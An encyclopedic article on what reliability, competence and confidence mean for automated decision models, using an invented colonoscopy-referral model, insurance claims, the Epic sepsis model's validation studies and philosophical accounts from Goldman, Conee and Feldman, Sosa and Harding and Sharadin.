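# Reliability, competence and confidence in automated decision-making

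## Automated decisions and the three words used to judge the models behind them

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to choose what happens in an individual case, such as whether a bank grants a loan, an insurer investigates a claim, or a hospital calls someone in for a scan. Most of these systems are built around a model, a piece of software that takes in facts about the case and returns a number or a label. Models range from short formulas to large neural networks, and their builders usually fit them to records of past cases.

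When people who buy, audit or work beside these systems judge the model, they tend to call it reliable or competent, or say that it is confident or that they are confident in it. These words name different properties, but people often use them together, as if a model with one of these properties must have the others. Each word also has several meanings, including technical meanings in one profession that people in another have never encountered.

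### From a case to an outcome

An invented example illustrates the steps. A clinic sees adults who have had abdominal pain for weeks. About one in ten has an inflammatory bowel disease. A colonoscopy can show who has it, but the test is unpleasant, carries a small risk and takes up a scarce appointment. The clinic cannot send everyone for one, so it uses a model to choose which patients to send.

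The model receives a case, made up of the patient's age, symptoms and blood results. It returns a *score*, here a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to be higher for patients who are more likely to have the disease. The system compares the score with a *threshold*, which the clinic has set at 0.10. If the score is at or above the threshold, the system takes the action and books a colonoscopy. If it is below, the patient goes home with advice. The outcome is whether the patient turns out to have the disease, which is sometimes known only months later.

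Not every score can be read as a probability. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Someone could set a threshold of 30 and treat everybody above it as at risk of diabetes, but an index of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of diabetes. A score between 0 and 1 looks more like a probability, but it may not be one either.

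The score is a forecast, the booking is a decision, and the disease is the outcome. ("Forecast" is a little loose, because the patient already has the disease or doesn't, and only the finding is still to come.) The same forecast can lead to different decisions. If two clinics ran the same model with thresholds of 0.10 and 0.30, a patient who scored 0.20 would get a colonoscopy at the first and advice at the second. A clear colonoscopy after a score of 0.15 doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. If the score is a sound probability, most patients who get it don't have the disease, and referring them may still be the right policy.

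In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan add a practical reason for keeping predictions and decisions apart. The person who decides is often an expert with her own evidence. A nurse at the clinic sees each score and can overrule the system, perhaps because she has evidence from examining the patient that the model lacks.

Weather forecasters have long distinguished a forecast's quality from its value. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, following the forecasting specialist Allan Murphy, defines quality as how well a forecast matches what happened and value as how much it helps somebody make a better decision. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but hardly any value. At an airport, where unforeseen fog is costly, forecasters may be right to issue fog warnings even if they often turn out to be false.

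Acting on a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *Classification* describes a model that flags a student as likely to drop out, after which the school steps in and the student stays. A referral cannot change whether a patient has bowel disease today, but if the clinic had chosen "emergency admission within a year" as its outcome, early treatment would prevent some admissions and make good forecasts look wrong. Also, the clinic learns the outcome quickly only for the patients it refers. If it wrongly sends a patient home, the patient may go to a different hospital and the clinic may never find out.

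### Counting the errors

A *false positive* is a patient without the disease whom the system refers. A *false negative* is a patient with the disease whom the system sends home. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in a stated set for which the output is correct. Suppose the clinic follows up 1,000 patients thoroughly enough to learn which of them have the disease, and 100 do. The table gives the results for three thresholds and for a rule that refers nobody.

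| Threshold | Referred | Cases found | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 205 | 90 | 115 | 10 | 87.5% |
| 0.30 | 130 | 75 | 55 | 25 | 92.0% |
| 0.50 | 80 | 55 | 25 | 45 | 93.0% |
| Never refer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90.0% |

The clinic's threshold has the lowest accuracy, below even a rule that uses no model and identifies none of the ill patients. This happens whenever the event is rare enough. *Classification* gives the example of a rule that always predicts that a given person will not die in traffic next year, which is right about nearly everyone but useless for assessing risk. So it helps to look at the two kinds of error separately. At a threshold of 0.10, the system refers 115 of the 900 healthy patients, a false positive rate of about 13%, and misses 10 of the 100 ill ones, a false negative rate of 10%. Raising the threshold lowers the false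 positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, but accuracy weights all errors equally. Suppose the clinic's doctors judge one missed case to be as bad as nine needless colonoscopies. If a needless colonoscopy counts as 1, the errors at 0.10 add up to 205 (nine times 10 missed cases, plus 115 needless colonoscopies), compared with 280 at 0.30, 430 at 0.50 and 900 if the clinic never refers anyone. On that judgement, 0.10 is the best choice, although it has the lowest accuracy in the table. A clinic with a severe shortage of appointments might weigh the errors differently and choose another threshold for the same model.

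All these figures are for a particular population. Statisticians represent a population as a *distribution*, which can be pictured as a long table. Each row combines a set of characteristics with an outcome and has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Drawing a case means picking a row at random, with probability equal to its weight. Grote and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that a case drawn from the distribution gets the correct output. The table is a simplification because it stays the same however many cases are drawn, while the people who come to a clinic change with the season, the referral rules and the neighbourhood.

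The proportion of referrals that reveal disease depends heavily on the population being tested. In a screening programme for people without symptoms, perhaps 20 in every 1,000 have the disease. Even if both error rates stayed the same, the system would find 18 cases and produce about 125 false positives. One referral in eight would reveal disease, compared with more than two in five at the clinic. Accuracy would hardly change, at about 87%, so it would not reflect this difference. The US standards institute NIST, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), therefore tells developers to pair accuracy figures with clearly defined test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

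### What each word can mean

| Word | Sense | Applied to the clinic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Truth ratio | Its outputs are correct for a high share of the patients in a stated class of situations |
| | Repeatability | The same patient's details, run again, give the same result |
| | Failure-free operation | The system does its job for a stated period under stated conditions |
| | Calibration (weather forecasting) | Of patients given 20%, about 20% have the disease |
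| Competence | Average performance | It does well on average over a set of test cases |
| | Best attainable performance | No other model would do better at this task |
| | Underlying ability | It can tell ill from healthy patients when conditions are suitable |
| Confidence | The model's (stated confidence) | The probability of being right that it attaches to one output |
| | The tester's (statistical confidence) | How strongly the test evidence supports a claim about the model |
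| | The user's (user confidence) | How sure the nurse is that this output is right |

Reliability causes the most trouble, because different professions use the word in different senses. The truth ratio comes from philosophy, and Grote and colleagues report a version in which a history of correct outputs justifies users in trusting a model. Engineers mean the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions", a definition NIST takes from an international standard. In the first draft of its framework, however, NIST had tied reliability to whether a model "consistently generates the same results", which is repeatability. A Bureau of Indian Standards document departs further from the philosophers' usage, stating that assessing reliability does not determine whether an output is factually correct. In *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, the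 Met Office calls a forecast system perfectly reliable if events given a 25% chance happen on 25% of occasions, and warns readers that this is a specialist meaning.

A model that returned 0.02 for every patient, whatever the blood results, would be reliable in some of these senses and unreliable in others. It would be perfectly repeatable, and it could run for ten years without an interruption. Since the clinic would refer nobody, the model's outputs would be correct for 90% of patients, a truth ratio that might sound respectable. A meteorologist would call the model unreliable because it gives a 2% chance of disease to a group of patients in which 10% have it. An engineer who counted missed cases as failures would also call it unreliable, even if it ran without interruption.

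Whether a model counts as competent depends on what it is compared to. People who test AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, mostly report the average success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat that rate as a measure of capability, separate from reliability, because a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be reliable within its limits. Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models*, use a more demanding standard, under which a model is competent at a task if no other model could achieve a better result. However, the best achievable result depends on the data. If blood results carried little information about bowel disease, the best possible model would count as competent even though it missed many patients.

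The remaining sense is closest to everyday speech. When the laboratory sends a month of results in the wrong units, the clinic's model makes a run of bad referrals. Its record and average performance both worsen, but it could still sort patients well if it received the right numbers. Most people would say that the model still had the ability but lacked the conditions to use it.

Confidence can mean the score a model attaches to an output or how sure a person feels about the model. The two can differ, as when a model attaches 98% to an output that a nurse doubts. A nurse may also feel sure of a model that nobody has tested properly. Health Education England, in *Key concept*, points out that a clinician can rightly trust a system overall and still may have good reason to give less weight to one of its outputs, given the patient and the other information available.

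### Naming the task

Much of this confusion shrinks when the claim specifies what the model is trusted to do. Philosophers who write about trust often use a three-part form, "A trusts B to do X". Vashistha and Farahi are interested in the model, so they drop the person who trusts and use "B is trustworthy to do X". People dispute whether "trust" is the right word for software, but the form is useful either way because it includes the task.

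A claim that the clinic's model is trustworthy should specify the task, the patients and how bad each kind of error is. For example, the model might be trustworthy for choosing which adults with lasting abdominal pain at this clinic should have a colonoscopy, given that a missed case is as bad as nine needless colonoscopies. Changing any of these details can change whether the claim is true. If the patients are children, the model may have little relevant data to draw on. If the model is used to choose patients who need no follow-up of any kind, its scores stay the same, but a false negative becomes far worse because no later appointment will catch it. Vashistha and Farahi accept that a model may be trustworthy for one set of tasks and not for another. NIST likewise defines validation as evidence that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application".

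Engineers ask for still more detail. According to Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence, and the evidence holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. Their example also shows why B must be defined as carefully as X. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, although no single component seems to have failed. At the clinic, B might be the model alone, or the model with its threshold, the laboratory's data feed and the nurse. A claim about the model alone does not carry over to the whole system.

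### A patient on steroid tablets

A 46-year-old man comes to the clinic after five weeks of pain. He takes steroid tablets for a joint complaint. Steroids reduce inflammation and so lower the blood marker that the model's scores mainly depend on. The model returns 0.02, and the system sends him home with advice.

Judging by the clinic's record, the model is reliable. Of the 795 followed-up patients who scored below the threshold, 785 were healthy, nearly 99%. Running the man's details a second time also gives 0.02.

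The model is not competent to judge him. In a patient on steroids, a low marker reveals little about the bowel, so the model cannot tell which of these patients are ill, however well it does with everyone else.

If the score is read as a probability, the system is 98% confident that the patient is free of the disease. The nurse, who has watched the system give correct results for months, is nearly as sure. The statistician who tested the model is not, because only four of the 1,000 patients in the follow-up took steroids, too few to support a claim either way.

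## Reliability as a record of correct outputs

The clinic's model gave the man on steroids a score of 0.02 and sent him home. Suppose the nurse believed he was healthy and didn't know how steroids affect the blood marker. Many people would say she had good reason for her belief, because the model had been right about nearly 99% of the patients it sent home. Philosophers call the theory behind this judgement "process reliabilism".

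### Goldman's theory

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true beliefs, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to false ones. Goldman thought that older rules, such as the rule that a belief is justified if the person is unable to doubt it, fail because they ignore how the person came to hold the belief. During the Watergate affair, he points out, somebody might have been so dazzled by the presidency that no evidence could make him doubt Nixon's word, and his belief in Nixon would still have been unjustified.

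Under this theory, beliefs can be more or less justified. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, because distant glimpses are wrong more often. A justified belief can also be false. Goldman sets no minimum for how often a process must produce true beliefs, because he thinks the everyday idea of justification is vague on this point. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. A person who has forgotten the evidence for something she learned years ago may still be justified in believing it.

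Processes that start from other beliefs need a different test, because good reasoning from false premises often leads to a false conclusion. Goldman requires these processes to be conditionally reliable, which means that enough of their outputs are true when their inputs are true. The clinic's model could pass this test even in the month when the laboratory sent results in the wrong units, although the longer process, from blood sample to the nurse's belief, would still be producing errors.

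Applying the theory to a model extends it slightly, because Goldman counted only events inside a person's nervous system as part of the process, though with some hesitation. One solution is to treat the model's output as a kind of testimony and ask how often people who accept it end up with a true belief. The nurse is then justified if outputs like this one are mostly correct.

On Goldman's theory, the nurse's belief is justified if the process is reliable, whether or not anyone has checked. But a hospital choosing a model has to find out whether the process is reliable, and it has only past outputs to go on. Goldman noticed that "tendency" could mean the long-run frequency of true beliefs, or could also cover realistic situations that never arise. He left the matter open because people ordinarily assume that both are close to the frequency they have observed, but that assumption often fails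 with models.

### Which cases belong in the record

A single event produces one belief, which is either true or false. Calculating a truth ratio requires grouping the event with others of the same type, but any event belongs to many types. Goldman raised this difficulty himself. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) argues that it defeats reliabilism.

In one example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree nearby and believes that it is a maple. She formed the belief by looking, which is fairly reliable, and by recognising maple leaves, which is more reliable. She also formed it by identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally a very poor method, although here the obstruction was a pane of glass. All three descriptions are true of the same event, so a theory that bases justification on reliability needs to specify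 which one determines whether she is justified.

The same thing happens with a model. Suppose an insurer uses one to decide whether its policies cover motor claims. The insurer's experts review 1,000 of the model's past outputs, 900 on routine claims and 100 on unusual ones. The insurer then receives a claim for a hire car damaged abroad.

| Class of claims | Reviewed | Correct | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
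| All claims | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Routine claims | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Unusual claims | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| Unusual claims from abroad | 25 | 10 | 40% |

The new claim belongs to every class in the table except the routine one, so the insurer could correctly quote 95%, 68% or 40% for it. The insurer could also narrow the class until it contained only this claim. The truth ratio would then be 100% or 0%, and "reliable" would mean only "correct this time". Goldman saw this danger and observed that people usually group processes broadly. But the broadest class gives 95%, which would justify believing an output about a foreign claim even though the model gets most foreign claims wrong.

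Conee and Feldman want a general rule for picking the class. Without one, they argue, reliabilism is like the theory that horses win races by being "the suitable type" of horse, when people find out which type was suitable by seeing which horse won. The rule must also give sensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and it must not bring in a different theory under another name, for example by dividing beliefs according to whether their evidence is good or bad. They reject classes taken from common sense, science and the context of the conversation, and call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". One of Goldman's everyday types, for instance, is "brief and hasty scanning". A quick glance is enough to tell that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has, so beliefs formed by the same type of process can differ greatly in how well justified they are.

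This objection is less serious for the insurer than for a philosopher, because the insurer does not need one rule for all beliefs. It can define its classes before anyone sees the results, use only facts that are available when a claim arrives, and publish several truth ratios instead of one. That prevents anyone from choosing the class that makes the model look best. The insurer still has to decide how fine the classes should be. A coarse class hides the 40%, while a very fine one contains too few past claims to support any figure.

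### Reliability close to the case

One response is to measure reliability on cases close to the one in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) distinguishes global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, which covers only situations linked to the one at hand. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argued in 2023 that machine learning gives a reason to prefer the local kind. Almost any image classifier does badly across all the inputs it could receive, since most of these are meaningless patterns of dots. If a model had to be reliable on all of them, nobody could gain a justified belief from it, which seems too strict.

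According to Grote and colleagues, Buijsman sets the local range using a measure of how similar other inputs are to the actual one. The range must be wide enough to rule out success by accident. In an example from this debate, a person multiplies numbers by adding them. She gets 2 × 2 right, so her method would look perfect if the range contained only that calculation. Including 2 × 3 and 3 × 3 shows that the method fails. Buijsman also limits the range to cases with similar content, because a model may recognise hammers well and printers badly. If the insurer's model rejects the hire car claim, the relevant cases are therefore similar claims that the model rejected or should have rejected.

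This works well for the hire car claim. Its nearest neighbours are other unusual claims, many of them from abroad, so the insurer would get a figure far below 95% and would know to be careful.

The man on steroids is a harder case because the inputs to the clinic's model do not include steroid use. A similarity measure built from those inputs groups him with other patients who have a low marker. Nearly all of them were healthy and the model was right about them, so his local truth ratio would be about as high as the overall figure for patients sent home. The clinic could add steroid use to the measure only if somebody already knew that it mattered, and it would then have just four past patients to compare him with.

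Buijsman could reply that the real similarities matter, whether or not anyone has recorded them. That may be a good answer to whether the nurse's belief is justified, but the clinic cannot calculate a truth ratio from differences it doesn't know about. The local measure helps most where the data already include the relevant differences. Elsewhere, choosing a class is still a problem, because someone has to decide which differences count.

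### When the cases change

Even a carefully chosen class contains only past cases. Statistical guarantees of a model's accuracy apply to new cases drawn from the same distribution as the test cases. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was built or tested on and those it is used on.

Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. The insurer's overall truth ratio is an average of two others, weighted by how common each kind of claim is:

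0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 68% = 95%

If the insurer starts selling policies to people who drive abroad and unusual claims rise to 40% of the total, the average becomes:

0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 68% = 86%

The model has not changed, and it is as accurate as before on each kind of claim. An insurer that had recorded the model's accuracy separately for each kind and knew the new mix of claims could have predicted the fall in overall accuracy.

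Reweighting doesn't help if the link between inputs and outcomes changes. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where mutations in the virus meant that many early symptoms lost their predictive value. A model that relied on those symptoms would make more mistakes about the same kinds of patient, so the old truth ratio for each kind would be out of date.

A model can also cause the shift. Grote and colleagues call this performativity, and their examples include epidemiological models that guide decisions about lockdowns and financial models that shape markets. Performativity can make good forecasts look wrong, as early treatment at the clinic could, but it can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Suppose a bank's model marks a small firm as likely to fail, the bank withdraws its credit, and the firm fails for lack of cash. The bank would count this as a correct output.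 Goldman discusses a similar case, in which a person's belief that something is about to happen makes it happen. Such beliefs would always be true, but he denies that this would make them justified.

A third problem arises when a model moves to a new site, where patients, equipment and record-keeping may differ. A model that reached right answers by a shortcut, such as marks that one hospital's staff add to scans, may not have that shortcut at the new site. Whether a model counts as robust therefore depends on which changes people can reasonably expect and how much accuracy they can accept losing, given how serious errors would be. Grote and colleagues report that methods for predicting shifts have been proven to work only under simplified conditions. In practice, developers make models robust by trial and error, combining knowledge of the field with tests on outside data and repeated retraining.

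### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software to look for warning signs. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that gives patients a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it throughout their stay. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

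*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, who had 38,455 hospital stays between them. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The study measured how well the model's scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest, using the *AUC* (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's internal documentation and other data the company had reported.

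The hospital had set its alert threshold within the range Epic suggested. At that threshold the model flagged about 840 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, a sensitivity of 33%. It missed about 1,700 and raised roughly 6,100 false alarms. When the model raised an alert it was right 12% of the time, and when it raised none it was right 95% of the time. These rates give a truth ratio of about 80% over all stays. A rule that never raised an alert would have scored 93%, so neither the overall figure nor the 95% gives much reason to trust the model.

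Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a correct output. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the Michigan researchers, who accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, and the Michigan team considered this definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The same scores can therefore produce different records of correct outputs, depending on who decides which patients had sepsis.

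The first version's results varied widely at other hospitals, with AUCs in outside evaluations ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that researchers from three universities found the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A new hospital could not have predicted the model's performance there from any single truth ratio.

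The 2021 result is about a version that Epic has since replaced. The company released version 2 in November 2022, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes two important changes. Hospitals can train the new version on their own patients, whereas the first version used the same weights at every hospital. Epic also trained version 2 to predict sepsis by an international clinical definition.

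*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | AUC | Flagged visits that led to sepsis |
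|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version did better than version 1 at every site. On the same visits, version 1 had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Even after local training, the sites differ a good deal, and if Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. Most alerts are still false alarms at every site.

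The figures also depend on what the researchers count as one case. Michigan's AUC is 0.82 when each visit counts as one case. It falls to 0.75 when each score counts as a separate case and the question is whether sepsis follows within four hours, and only about 2% of high scores are then right. Both figures leave out 30% of Michigan's visits with sepsis because the patient met the definition within an hour of the start of care, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores at that stage.

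Version 2 was already raising alerts during the study, so it may have affected its own record. The study's clinical definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can make a patient more likely to count as a sepsis case, and so make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues think any such effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1. But version 1 ran without showing alerts during the study, so the effect would have favoured version 2 in the comparison. The study was not designed to test whether the alerts saved lives.

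According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2.

### Computational reliabilism

A hospital that cannot see inside a model may want more than a truth ratio before it relies on the outputs. Computational reliabilism is an attempt to describe what else could justify that reliance. As Grote and colleagues recount, Durán and Formanek developed the idea in 2018 for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021. It keeps Goldman's thought that a good process justifies belief in its results, and adds four kinds of evidence that the process is good:

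- verification and validation, through formal methods and performance on standard tests
- robustness analysis, which tests the model under varied conditions
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, with use that follows the standards of the field
- expert knowledge, including whether the model deserves the trust of relevant specialists.

None of these requires anyone to understand how the model works inside, which is their main attraction, since large neural networks are very hard to interpret.

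The Epic model shows that the four kinds of evidence need careful reading. The developer had validated version 1 itself, and hundreds of hospitals had implemented it. Someone who counted installations as successes would have rated its history highly. Wong and colleagues point out in their 2026 study that hospitals often adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients, so widespread use was weak evidence that the model worked. Testing at several sites, the second kind of evidence, revealed the problem.

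Grote and colleagues object more generally that the last two kinds of evidence depend on a well-ordered setting, in which people in the field agree on how to use and judge the model. Models are often introduced into fields that lack such agreement, or they disrupt the agreement that existed. Legal scholars and philosophers still dispute how much weight judges should give to algorithmic estimates of risk, so it is hard to tell whether a court is using one properly. Computational reliabilism is meant to explain how far people are entitled to believe these models, but in such cases it would take the answer for granted. The argument over the definition of sepsis suggests that this can happen even in hospitals, where professional standards are comparatively strong.

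Defenders can partly answer this by pointing out that the theory's four kinds of evidence are a collection of good practices that each field fills in for itself. What counts as proper use in particle physics differs from what counts in a clinic. A field's evidence can be useful before all its disputes are settled. The Michigan researchers and Epic disagreed about the definition of sepsis, but a hospital that knew which definition it cared about could still learn from the 2021 test. This reply is weaker for a field where people disagree about what the model is for.

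Another objection is that a good reason to believe an output may not be a good reason to act on it. If a bank's model is usually right about who will fail to repay, its staff may be justified in believing a particular output. The applicant can still ask whether it is fair to refuse her on the basis of what happened to other people, and whether she can challenge the decision. A higher truth ratio wouldn't settle either question. Computational reliabilists can accept this, since their theory is about when to believe an output, but it means that a model could satisfy all four conditions and the bank could still lack a good reason to act on its output.

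Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, doubts that a track record can even justify believing that a neural network is reliable. He calls this kind of support "brute induction". Training often produces many networks that do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use, so the test results give no way of choosing between them. In some fields, so many different rare events are possible that even a large test set includes only some of them, though one or another will occur quite often in practice. Scientists could examine how a more transparent model represents the world and work out where it is likely to fail, but they mostly can't do this with neural networks. Duede still thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but that the justification must come from something other than past success alone.

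His argument is strongest against a single test before release. It is weaker against computational reliabilism, which adds varied testing, experience in use and expert judgement to the test score. A hospital that keeps checking outputs on its own patients will also notice some failures that the original test could not reveal, although the rarest may take years to appear. Looking inside the model would help if the methods for doing so were dependable. Grote and colleagues note that current explanation techniques can be wrong, contradict one another and be deliberately manipulated, so a hospital that relied on them would also need evidence of their reliability.

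## Competence as the ability behind the record

A truth ratio shows how often a process has produced correct outputs, but not why they were correct. An archer might hit the target nine times out of ten because she shoots well, or because a friend keeps moving the target to where her arrows land. Her score would be the same either way. Process reliabilists judge a belief by the process that produced it, while virtue epistemologists judge it by the abilities of the person who holds it. Ernest Sosa, who brought virtue epistemology into modern philosophy, uses archery to explain what an ability adds.

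### Sosa's archer

Sosa calls a shot *accurate* if it hits the target and *adroit* if it shows the archer's skill. A shot is *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, a gust blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back onto the target. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because the arrow hit thanks to the second gust. Sosa likewise treats knowledge as belief that is true because the believer formed it competently.

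For Sosa, a competence is a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries. Something can have a disposition without ever displaying it, as a glass can be fragile and never break. Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, sets out the three parts that Sosa thinks a complete competence needs. The *seat* is the innermost ability, the *shape* is the person's overall inner state at the time, and the *situation* is the external circumstances. Sosa uses the example of a driver in *Epistemic Explanations*, and the three parts apply fairly well to the clinic's model.

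| Part | A driver | The clinic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | Has learned to drive | The formula, with weights fitted to past patients |
| Shape | Is awake and sober | The right version is running without faults |
| Situation | Has a sound road and good weather | Blood results arrive in the right units, for the kind of patient the model suits |

Only performance in conditions normal for the activity bears on competence, so a miss in a hurricane doesn't count against an archer. In the month when the laboratory sent results in the wrong units, the model's seat and shape were intact and only its situation was bad. The case of the man on steroids is harder to classify. Steroids hide the signal the model depends on, as fog hides a road, which suggests a bad situation. But a model fitted to records that included steroid use might have learned to judge such patients by other signs, so this model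 arguably lacks part of the skill. The clinic could stop using the model for these patients or try to build a better one.

Convention partly determines where the seat of a competence ends and its situation begins. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its architecture and parameters (the numbers set in training). They treat the user's instructions, the software that cuts text into pieces and the method of choosing each next word as background conditions. But they add that a feature may count as part of the model if every evaluation keeps it fixed.

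### Failures that hide an ability

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, what the speaker does with that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". She knows the right form, but something prevented her from using it. An English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin, however, lacks the knowledge.

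Psychologists try to tell these cases apart by removing the obstacle. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface. Their poor hand control had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words but never the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the ability itself.

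Firestone wants the same care in judging machines. Some image-recognition networks confidently label certain noise patterns "crossword puzzle", although the patterns look meaningless to people. But these networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels, which has no entry for "bars on a swirling background". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, their choices matched the networks' more often than chance would predict. At least part of the strange behaviour came from the limited choice of answers.

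A restricted choice of answers does not explain every failure. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. All nine performed at or near chance, although they easily learned to judge whether two shapes were touching. People and machines had the same two possible answers, so the restriction could not explain the gap. The result applies to the convolutional networks of that period and not to image models in general.

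One of Firestone's examples is less convincing for someone judging a particular model. Many networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. When researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the right category, the networks classified by shape. Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape but had never needed to. Harding and Sharadin regard a retrained model as a new one. The experiment shows what this kind of network can learn, which doesn't help a hospital that has bought the original model. But they accept that if very little retraining is enough, that is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability.

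### Successes without the ability

The opposite mistake is to infer an ability from a good record. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who separates Ming vases from forgeries with great success. He may have seen all these vases before and memorised which were genuine. Or he may be picking out the damaged vases, which works only because those happen to be the forgeries.

Language models can score well on a test for reasons other than the ability it is meant to measure. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues examined BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples written to make those rules fail. In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard set of cause-and-effect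 pairs, so its answers on that set were poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

### What it takes to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin propose an account meant to avoid both mistakes. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They count an output as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at that task, and they don't assume that the model has intentions.

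One suggested test of competence is to change the input and see whether the output changes when it should. It should change if the difference matters to the task and stay the same if only irrelevant details differ. Suppose a user tells a language model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct. But if the user replaces 23 with 24, the model still answers 57, so it was following the instruction and not adding.

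To evaluate whether a model has a capability, a tester runs it on many cases under several sets of background conditions, such as different instructions. She discards the outputs that do not count as attempts and checks how often the rest are correct. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions.

Suppose the insurer gives a language model 200 claims. For 60 of them, the model only returns the same sentence telling the customer to speak to an adviser. It decides the other 140 and gets 133 right, so its success rate is 66.5% over all the claims and 95% over those it attempted. The 95% is the relevant figure for the model's capability, since different instructions might produce decisions on the other 60. But if the insurer cannot change the instructions, the success rate it will get is 66.5%. The 95% could also be misleading if the 60 were the unusual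 claims, because the tester would then have evidence only about routine claims. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from a model that attempts a narrow range of cases.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes *latent* capabilities, which can be brought out by changing the instructions or adjusting the model's internal activity, from *absent* ones, which require more training. Developers often train language models to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly reduces how often the models attempt such tasks and leaves the ability in place. They admit perfect refusal training would be a problem for their account. If nothing could ever make the model attempt the task, most people would say it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One possible repair is to count only actions that the model has a realistic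 chance of taking.

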